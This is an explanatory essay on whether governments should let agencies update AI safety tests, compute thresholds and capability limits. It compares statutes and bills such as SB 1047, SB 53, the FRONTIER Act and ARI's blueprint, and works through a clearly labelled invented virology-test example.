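# Whether governments can let agencies update AI safety tests as capabilities change

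## What it would mean to let an agency update AI safety tests

An AI safety test, which researchers also call an evaluation, is a defined procedure for measuring whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or whether its safeguards hold. One test might measure how well a model finds software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and another how much it helps an untrained person with laboratory work. Lawmakers care about these tests because they want to place duties on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law draws the line differently), and they need a way to tell which models are dangerous. Models improve within months, so a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may no longer do so next year.

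A legislature can write the test into a statute and amend the statute whenever the test stops working, or it can give an agency a standing power to update, which is a lasting legal authority to revise tests or limits without a new statute. The European Union's AI Act contains such a power. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety statutes, but Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

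*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between drafting high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and drafting specific rules. Most actual proposals contain both, so the important question is which parts the legislature fixes and which parts someone else may change.

### Five layers of a safety law

The principle is the goal or duty written in the statute, such as preventing models from giving serious help with mass-casualty weapons. The coverage threshold is the next layer down, and it is the measure that determines which models or developers the law applies to. The safety test and the capability limit come next. The limit is the test result at which a duty, restriction or ban begins. The last layer is the consequence, which can be a report to the government, extra safeguards, a delay or a ban on release.

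An agency that could freely change the principle would be close to a legislature, because changing the principle changes what the law is for. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes a middle course. It would list five kinds of risk in the statute: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The regulator could add to the list but could not summarily remove anything. The power to add is still considerable, because every covered developer would have to test for a risk that Congress never named. Loose wording in the statute also gives the agency this kind of power. A duty to be "safe and secure" leaves almost everything to the agency, while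 a ban on giving novices serious help with biological weapons leaves it to decide what counts as "serious", "help" and "novice".

Changing the coverage threshold changes which developers must comply but not what they must do. Most laws base the threshold on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training, and the regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have delegated less. It would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027 but kept a $100 million cost minimum in the bill itself, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

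Whether an agency can raise or lower a threshold matters as much as how far it can move it. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the version described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations* warns that better training methods may produce highly capable models below a fixed compute figure. An agency that could only raise the thresholds could exempt more developers from the law, but it could not extend the law to cover those models.

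In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want a broader power that would let officials replace the metric as well as the number. They also point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can know a model's test results until the model exists. Tests therefore suit rules about release much better than rules about whether training may start.

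Choosing a test is mostly a scientific task, but choosing the limit means deciding how much risk the public should bear. The two are hard to separate because a score can't be used to judge safety until someone decides which score is too high. Under both the ARI blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, the developer first chooses both in its safety framework, a published document that states its tests, capability limits and responses. The government then sets minimum requirements for the framework. The ARI blueprint also lets the technical standards loosen as safety science advances, provided the public's safety margin is no smaller than in the previous cycle.

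The consequence largely determines what the other powers are worth. An agency that rewrites a test has modest power if a bad result leads only to a report, and something near a veto over a product if the same result leads to a ban. The proposals differ widely here:

- ARI would let senior officials halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
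- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order lasting 45 days and a final one lasting 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing and go to court.
- A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would leave suspension to a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request, as CNA reported from an account in Politico.

### An invented example

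The following case and its numbers are invented. A statute forbids companies from releasing any model that gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon. It lets an agency choose the test and set the limit.

In the first year the agency chooses a written test of 300 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Specialists get 60% right on average and novices 20%. The agency bars companies from releasing a model that scores above 60%, reasoning that a model which outscores a specialist could stand in for one.

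A year later every new model scores above 95, including small ones that seem to be of little use to a novice. If the agency keeps the rule, it must ban every new model, which the legislature never decided to do. Raising the limit to 98 would be no better, because at scores that high, most of the difference between models comes from a handful of badly worded questions.

So the agency replaces the test with a controlled trial. One group of novices works with the model, another has only ordinary internet search, and both attempt harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. In the search group, 10% succeed, compared with 22% in the model group, so the model has raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. The agency can't determine from the trial whether that is serious help, because the trial doesn't show where to set the limit. The company may release the model if the limit is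 15 points, but not if it is 10.

The agency can convert the old limit to the new test by running the new trial on last year's model that scored exactly 60, the highest score the old rule allowed. If that model raises the success rate by 8 points, the old limit is roughly 8 points on the new test. A limit of 15 would then nearly double the help the law allows, without any change to the statute. A condition like ARI's, that the safety margin may not shrink, would rule out 15. Without such a condition, the agency could present the looser limit as a technical revision.

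The results are also subject to sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point result runs from about 2 to 22 points, and the 8-point figure for the old model is nearly as uncertain. The agency must decide whether its limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval, a routine statistical choice about the burden of proof that here determines whether a company can sell its product. With a limit of 15 points, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

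In the example, the principle, the coverage threshold and the consequence stay as the legislature set them. The agency changes only the test and the limit, but it still has the power to decide which models reach the public.

### The instruments, by speed and legal force

How much an agency can do in a year depends on which legal instrument it uses. The table lists these instruments roughly from strongest to weakest.

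| Instrument | Who changes it | Time for a change | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | No fixed time, often years | Binding; prevails over everything below |
| Delegated act (EU) | The European Commission, subject to veto by Parliament or Council | Months | Binding, but only on non-essential parts of a law |
| Rule after notice and comment (US) | The agency | About six months to over four years | Binding |
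| Interim final rule (US) | The agency | Takes effect first, comments follow | Binding if the agency had legal grounds to skip the usual steps |
| Incorporated technical standard | A standards body writes it, the agency adopts it | The time for the standard plus the time for a rule | Binding in the version that the rule names |
| Guidance | The agency | Weeks or months | Not binding in itself |
| Informal test protocol | The testing team | Days or weeks | None |

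In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual US procedure for binding agency rules, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments, answers them and issues the rule. The range in the table comes from *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), which gathered estimates from several agencies. With an interim final rule, the agency issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards, and Congress can authorise this in advance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to deal with a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

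A delegated act lets the European Commission amend or supplement an EU law without repeating the full legislative process. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in its most closely supervised class, and the Commission can change that figure by delegated act.

Technical standards do not fit the ranking neatly. Engineers may revise a standard often, but Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation using it must name a particular version and cannot adopt later ones automatically. Congress can pass a statute that adopts future versions. For example, the federal definition of a drug refers to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of drug standards.

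Lawmakers can put the principle in a statute, the capability limit in a rule and the details of the test in guidance or a protocol. This reserves the slow procedure for the decisions that cost companies most. That procedure has some value, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* acknowledges, because public comments can correct an agency's mistakes and make it answer for its choices. But a change to the protocol alone can still make the limit stricter or looser, as the example above shows.

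Two of the main public testing bodies work almost entirely at the bottom of the table. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models through voluntary agreements, including those with three developers described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that CAISI had no statute of its own when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one. CAISI's new name appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change probably follows from a presidential order to rename AI "super intelligence" across the government, which Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) covers. Most proposals still use the older name.

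The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It has tested leading models for dangerous skills in fields such as biology and cyber security, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), but it has no statutory powers. Both institutes can revise a test as soon as their staff find a fault in it, in large part because no legal duty depends on the result. By contrast, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, acts under a binding law, the AI Act.

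### Four views on who should revise the tests

One view is that the legislature should state the principles and an agency should set and revise the tests and limits. ARI's blueprint follows this approach. A second view is that the limits should stay in statute, so that only elected lawmakers can change them. Anthropic's draft does this in part. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. But these limits are amounts of harm, so someone must still decide which test results indicate a risk of that much harm.

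Others would leave the tests to developers and have licensed private bodies check the work. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on such bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations. The government would license them to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The bill is a hybrid, since Commerce would also set minimum requirements. Its terms may change, as Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it in November 2026, according to the Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite.

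The fourth view favours government testing without binding rules. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the order provides for government access to a new model for up to 30 days and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make such reviews mandatory.

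People disagree partly about whether Congress may legally let an agency choose a limit that can keep a product off the market. They also disagree about speed, because revising a binding rule may take longer than a model takes to become obsolete. The record of other regulators with similar powers can be interpreted in more than one way. Agencies' capacity is also disputed, since the companies that build frontier models understand them best.

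That dependence on the companies can also lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates over the public interest. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but would not let those who might gain from weak oversight write them. The government of the day can also put pressure on an agency. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. According to CNA, the US government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

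## The case for principles in law and tests set by an agency

Supporters of giving an agency standing power to update the tests argue first that it would be faster. Schuett and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the more often a requirement needs to change, the stronger the case for giving it to someone who can change it easily. Legislation usually takes the longest. Standards bodies can also be slow because many members may have to agree, so Congress would not necessarily save time by giving the tests to a standards body.

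Legislatures do sometimes keep up. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. But adding a kind of information to a list is easier for lawmakers than working out whether a biology test still separates dangerous models from safe ones.

An agency can also keep learning after the law has passed, because it sees results from several companies and hears about accidents. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using incident reports this way. Officials would start with a narrow set of harms, because some earlier reporting systems had criteria so broad that useful reports were hard to find. They would review the reports often, and the legislature could let them widen the criteria as new risks appeared.

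Supporters also argue that a fixed threshold becomes a worse indicator of danger over time. Suppose that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, so a threshold still set at 10²⁶ would be eight times too high. Bommasani and colleagues give other reasons to distrust training compute. Models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of it, and developers now use more computation when a model answers questions, which a training figure leaves out. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also shown that a small firm can build an influential model. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as an easy first filter, and they want thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification".

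Their report takes no position on any particular bill, so it supports updating without settling how much power an agency should have. It does suggest that any threshold an agency sets should measure something outsiders can check. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not. An agency that replaces compute with a test result would be less likely to have this problem, because another laboratory can repeat a test.

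The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into draft law. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined a permit system and a dedicated government office with hardware monitoring, new liability rules and emergency powers. A later version (Center for AI Policy, 2025) exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. For the rest, a new Frontier AI Administration would review reports from independent auditors and could demand more safeguards before it let a company deploy a model.

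The Center's draft gives the head of the office full power to make rules through the usual procedure, including rules that change any of the bill's technical thresholds. The stated purpose is to keep the definitions protective as algorithms become more efficient. This is a very broad standing power, since the same office would decide whom the law covers, which safeguards are enough and who gets a permit. The main restraint on changing a threshold is that the new definition must still protect the public against major security risks.

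Several states have chosen a lighter approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state bills that developers should have to publish safety frameworks. ARI objects that none of these laws requires the frameworks to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

### When the agency should start writing tests

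Schuett and colleagues support only part of this case. They recommend that lawmakers begin with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. More specific rules would follow as good practice became clear. In 2024 they did not think legislators, regulators or standards bodies were ready to specify how developers should test their models.

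Their main reason was elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. The best methods differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know which ones work on theirs. If an agency required every developer to use one protocol, the tests could miss some of a model's abilities and pass a dangerous model as safe. Schuett and colleagues thought regulators were better placed to judge whether a company's own safety practices were adequate. They made an exception for reporting duties, which they thought regulators could already write in detail because the information a government needs is fairly clear.

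They also describe an industry that moved in the opposite direction. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, then loosened them from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. The comparison is imperfect, because the US military developed nuclear technology and the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators. But the nuclear case shows that an agency may need to withdraw detailed rules as well as add them.

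### Planned adaptation

Researchers who study regulation use the term "planned adaptation" for designing rules to change as knowledge improves. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for it. The government must commit in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch, and it must make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

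The researchers looked for examples among 32 US initiatives and found five, which dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. They excluded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed rules in substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence and did not use it. For example, the highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

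Air pollution regulation is the most developed example. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The EPA has repeatedly missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. But the reviews have changed many standards, tightening some and relaxing others.

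McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Officials had reasons to resist it. Companies may think it unfair to be made to obey a rule that the agency could soon relax, an agency that changes its mind can look weak, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. A statute that only permits an agency to update its tests may therefore produce few updates. A stronger statute would require the agency to review its tests by a set date, a duty that a court can enforce.

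A scheduled review also gives researchers a reason to produce evidence. If everyone treats a decision as permanent, few people will pay to find out whether it was right. Before reviews of the limits on fine airborne particles, Congress gave the EPA more research money than it had asked for, and a ten-year programme targeted the main gaps in knowledge. The same could happen with AI testing, where the science is new and funders would know from the review date when they need results.

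Interest in the approach has grown. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference where academics, regulators and companies discussed applying it to emerging technologies. But Craig and Ruhl (2014) argue in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* that administrative law has to change to accommodate repeated adjustment. Otherwise, an agency with permission to update its tests may have to follow a procedure designed for lasting decisions.

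### The ARI blueprint, clause by clause

ARI's August 2026 blueprint comes close to planned adaptation. It is an outline for legislation, and ARI says its view of any final bill will depend on the wording.

For each of the five risk domains in the statute, the developer must explain how it tests for the risk, why its methods are good enough, which results oblige it to respond, and when it will notify the federal authorities. ARI would let the regulator add domains but not summarily remove them, arguing that Congress will have written each one into the statute. That argument does not apply to domains the regulator adds itself, and the blueprint does not make clear whether the regulator could remove one that proved to be a mistake.

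The regulator would review the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, though the blueprint does not give its length. It would draw on developers' commitments and research, technical analysis from CAISI, independent studies and the findings of government examiners. If one company showed that a measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of all companies. This would spread good practice, but it might also discourage companies from revealing costly safeguards that they would then have to keep. However, a company ahead of its rivals might welcome a requirement that forced them to catch up.

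Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private verifiers might later help with the first task, but the government would always judge whether the framework is adequate. The government's findings would inform the next set of standards, providing the new evidence that planned adaptation needs. However, the blueprint would allow a single department to hold all these functions. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule.

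The regulator should review the 10²⁶ compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. This answers much of the worry about drift, but the duty to review covers only compute. The $100 million spending condition would still apply, so lowering the compute threshold would not cover a company that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

ARI accepts that setting standards may sometimes be too slow, so it would let senior officials named in the statute issue emergency orders to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall it. If the government asked a court within 72 hours to extend an order, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. This makes emergency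 orders a poor substitute for an up-to-date test, because officials might know that a test no longer detects a dangerous capability and still have no evidence that harm is imminent.

**Disclosures about automated research.** Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and within four business days of any material change. Congress would set the broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would set the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. ARI wants the reports partly because its review cycles work only if they can keep pace with capabilities. But the findings would feed into the next cycle, and the blueprint describes no way to revise the standards early. If an alarming report arrived just after a review, the government would have to wait for the next one to act on it, unless the danger was grave enough for an emergency order.

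The whole scheme would end nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Each function would be reviewed in the later years. One of the reviews would be by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's federal proposal for specifying the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and threshold definitions on which the rest of the proposal depended. ARI's blueprint has a milder form of the same problem. It doesn't specify the length of the cycle or define "safety margin", a term its rule against weakening the standards depends on.

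### A floor that can only rise

ARI wants minimum standards that can be raised but not lowered, because developers can currently revise their own safety commitments whenever they like. Such a rule would also stop a later administration from quietly weakening the tests for a company it favours. A test that is too lenient could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, which is worse than the product delay caused by one that is too strict, so it may be reasonable to make tests easier to tighten than to loosen.

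The blueprint is inconsistent about whether standards can be relaxed. Its summary states that they "never fall below a level already set", but it later allows the technical standards to relax as AI safety advances, provided the safety margin does not shrink. It also promises that developers will not be able to deploy systems that show "previously prohibited behavior". If a high score on a test counts as behaviour, that promise would stop the regulator from raising the permitted score, even after finding that the score meant nothing.

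ARI's distinction between a technical standard and a safety margin works well when safeguards improve. Suppose a regulator bars models above a certain level of biological skill because novices could misuse them, and developers then find a reliable way to block dangerous requests. The regulator could loosen the technical standard to allow a more skilled model and still keep the same safety margin, because the public would face no more risk than before.

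The distinction is also useful when a test measures the wrong thing. The EPA first limited the total weight of particles in the air. Research then tied the harm more closely to small particles, so the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. A town with a lot of coarse dust and little fine soot could fail the old standard and pass a newer one. Because the limits covered different particles, the agency had to compare the effects on health to tell whether the change had made the rules stricter. An AI regulator that replaces a test would likewise have to measure the margin as a risk of harm, since scores on different tests are not comparable.

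The distinction is much harder to apply to a test that was needlessly strict from the start. In a new version of the invented virology example, the agency meant to allow models that raise novices' success rate by up to 8 percentage points and believed that a score of 60 marked that level. A larger trial then shows that a model scoring 60 adds only 2 points, and a model has to score 80 to add 8. The agency wants to raise the limit to 80.

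Whether it may do so depends on what "margin" means. If the margin is the risk the agency meant to allow, it is still 8 points. But if it is the risk the public actually faced, the new limit would allow four times as much help as before, and the agency would have to keep a limit it had set by mistake. ARI promises that the public will never be "exposed to lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle". A court could read this promise either way, because "exposed" suggests the actual risk and "set" suggests the intended one.

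The blueprint also ties any relaxation to "advances in AI safety", which may not include finding that an old test was badly designed. A bill based on the blueprint would need to explicitly allow the regulator to correct its own errors, whether the correction makes a test stricter or looser.

One way to do this is to define the margin as a tolerated level of risk and a required level of confidence. Suppose the rule is that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in success rate must be below 10 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10% succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. The increase is 5 points, but the interval extends to about 14, so the model fails. If a trial with 1,000 people in each group finds the same success rates, the interval extends only to about 8, and the model passes. It passes because the evidence is better, while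 the tolerated risk and required confidence stay the same. Companies would also have a reason to pay for larger trials.

This would deal with strictness that comes from thin evidence, but not with a regulator that chose too low a tolerance for risk, because that choice is a value judgement that more data will not correct. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that agencies publish a table of the value judgements behind a rule, separate from their plan for what to measure. If an AI regulator did this, companies and the public could see whether a looser limit came from new evidence or from a greater willingness to accept risk.

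If an agency can never loosen a standard, officials may set a weak one or wait another cycle for better evidence. Developers and examiners would also keep spending time on tests that no longer protect anyone, and the public would wait longer for useful models, including ones that could help defenders find and repair software flaws. The EPA's reviews would have had less value if the agency could only have tightened its limits.

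If the agency had no clear power to correct mistakes, a needlessly strict floor would stay in place until Congress changed the law or the law expired at its nine-year sunset. Both remedies depend on Congress, whose slowness was the reason for letting the agency set standards. If Congress failed to renew the law in time, the sound standards would lapse along with the mistaken one.

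## The case for keeping the limits in statute

Defenders of statutory limits can accept that legislatures are slow, but they disagree that setting a capability limit is technical work. No trial could show whether the limit in the invented virology example should be 10 percentage points or 15, and defenders want voters to be able to remove the people who make that choice.

### Votes that legislators must defend

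David Schoenbrod, an American law professor, made the best-known version of this argument in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993). Legislators gain from promising benefits and lose from imposing costs. A statute that states only a goal lets them take credit for the goal while an agency imposes the costs. For example, every member of Congress can vote to stop AI models from helping terrorists make weapons, and the costs come later, when an official sets a numerical limit. Members can then write to the agency on behalf of companies that find the limit too strict, or call a hearing if a disaster shows it was too loose.

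Schoenbrod fought in the 1970s to make the EPA take lead out of petrol. Congress had told the agency to protect public health, but the agency took years to act. He came to believe that Congress would have acted sooner if it had been unable to leave the decision to an agency. Nobody can test that directly, but Congress did set some limits itself in the same period. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of two major pollutants by 90% within about five years. Carmakers got several extensions but eventually met the targets. But measuring exhaust gas is much easier than measuring a model's skill at biology, so this success may not carry over to AI.

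AI has become an election issue, which suggests that a challenger could use an unpopular vote on AI safety against an incumbent. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their energy use, so it doesn't show that voters would follow a debate about biology tests. Few voters will ever know how their senator voted on a test limit, and the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1980s that delegation can even make government more responsive, because agencies answer to a president whom the whole country elects.

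A limit in a statute is also harder to overturn in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a company can challenge an agency's definition on several grounds that it could not use against a statute, such as that Congress never gave the agency the authority to set it.

### Knowing the rule before training begins

A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before it can sell anything. Suppose that when training begins, the limit on how much a model may raise novices' success rate is 15 points, and the finished model raises it by 12. If an agency lowers the limit to 10 in the meantime, the company can't release the model without further work, even though it followed the rules in place when it spent the money. A legislature could also lower the limit, but only by passing a bill, which the company would know about in advance and could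 oppose in public.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, reflects this concern. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Predictability is a stronger argument for fixing a coverage threshold than for fixing a capability limit. Developers can estimate compute before training but not test results, so even a permanent limit of 15 points would leave a company unsure whether its model would pass. A legislature could also protect investment by letting an agency change a limit but applying the change only to models whose training starts at least six months later. The drawback is that a model already in training might be dangerous,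 and the new limit would not apply to it.

### How an agency could widen or empty the law

An agency can change a law's reach by defining its words. *Legal Considerations* describes a federal law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, a range Congress had never voted on. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of more than 1 horsepower were not small. The department won, under a rule of deference that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

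The executive can also remove a definition entirely. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the definition. A rule made under a statute would be harder for a later president to undo, because the agency would have to go through rulemaking again and defend the change in court. But undoing the rule would still be easier than repealing the statute.

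The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal proposal from Representative Ted Lieu, shows how much power a legislature might delegate to one official. It would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and Crowell & Moring report that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Under the July 2026 draft (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), the Secretary would also update the definitions of the companies and technology covered, within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The Secretary would therefore decide both who was subject to shutdown orders and when to issue them. The factors to consider when updating the definitions include the burden on small businesses, which favors covering less, and the need to cover work that could advance capabilities relevant to national security, which favors covering more. The Secretary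 could use these factors to justify a change in either direction.

### Agencies that advise and legislatures that decide

A legislature can get expert advice and still make the decision itself, as in SB 53 and two US Senate bills. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same figure as its starting point, and Congress would have to approve any alternative definition, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The table compares these with two proposals that let an agency decide for itself.

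| Law or bill | What can change | Who proposes a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Definitions of covered models and developers | Department of Technology, every year | Legislature |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (US Senate, 2024) | Definition of a covered model | Secretary of Commerce, at least every two years | Congress |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate, 2025) | Definition of an advanced AI system | Secretary of Energy | Congress |
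| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Compute figures only | Government Operations Agency | The same agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House, 2026 draft) | Definitions of covered companies and technology | Secretary of Homeland Security, every year | The same official |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress would apply the same approach to the whole system of oversight. It would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme and, within 360 days, send Congress a report recommending a permanent system of federal oversight based on the results. Congress would then choose its limits after seeing test data, which answers the complaint that legislators set limits in ignorance. But the data would become dated while Congress debated.

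New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is harder to classify. As amended, it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that appears to have some power to make rules. That power wouldn't normally let the office replace the thresholds in the Act, because, as *Legal Considerations* explains, a regulation can usually clarify a definition in a statute but not override it.

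The legislature can ignore advice. SB 53 requires an annual report but no vote on it, so legislators could leave an outdated definition in place without recording a position. Schoenbrod complained about this kind of evasion, and he has argued for a stricter system in which agencies draft major rules but the rules take effect only if Congress votes for them. For AI tests, this would need a fast procedure with a guaranteed vote by a set date, and Congress would have to be willing to use it.

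SB 53 also leaves the most important numbers, the capability limits, to the companies. Each developer chooses the test results at which it will act. The legislature decides which developers are covered, and the law defines a catastrophic risk partly by amounts of harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish how they assess such risks.

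### How SB 1047 changed

California's legislature went through most of these choices while drafting SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computing power that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The comparison would use common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

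The performance condition was a clever way to keep a law up to date without an agency. The legislature had fixed a level of capability, so as training methods improved, the law would automatically cover models that reached that level with less computing power.

But somebody still had to measure that level. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so developers would have had to guess how a 10²⁶ model would have performed. *Legal Considerations* also warns that if a federal law used this wording without naming an agency to set each year's figure, companies could challenge any agency that tried to set it. They might win, and until a court ruled, nobody could be sure which models the law covered.

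Opponents said the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance condition and covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if the further training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would set both compute thresholds, but the cost thresholds would stay in the statute. If the agency missed that date, the original compute thresholds would still apply.

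At first the cost condition would have excluded nobody, because 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. It would have started to exclude models as computing got cheaper. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price halves every two years. After six years the same training costs $12.5 million, and a developer can use up to 8 × 10²⁶ operations without going over $100 million. If the agency then cut the compute figure to 10²⁵ because small models had become dangerous, the rule would cover no additional models, since any model trained with fewer than 8 × 10²⁶ operations would still cost too little to be covered. The agency could change which models were covered only by raising the figure above 8 × 10²⁶, which would exempt more of them.

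A defender of statutory limits could call this a success, because legislators promised smaller companies that the law would not apply to them and no official could break that promise. But the law would have covered less each year without any vote to narrow it. Leaving a number fixed can change a law's effect as much as an agency's revision can, and legislators can avoid responsibility for the change. The history also shows that companies can pressure a legislature as well as a regulator, although the public could at least compare the two versions of the bill.

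Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he called adaptability critical. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not let any agency change the thresholds set in the law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A limit set in statute still binds companies that withdraw their voluntary promises. A federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would set such a limit by permanently banning "artificial superintelligence", with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who broke the law. Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their own promises to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind.

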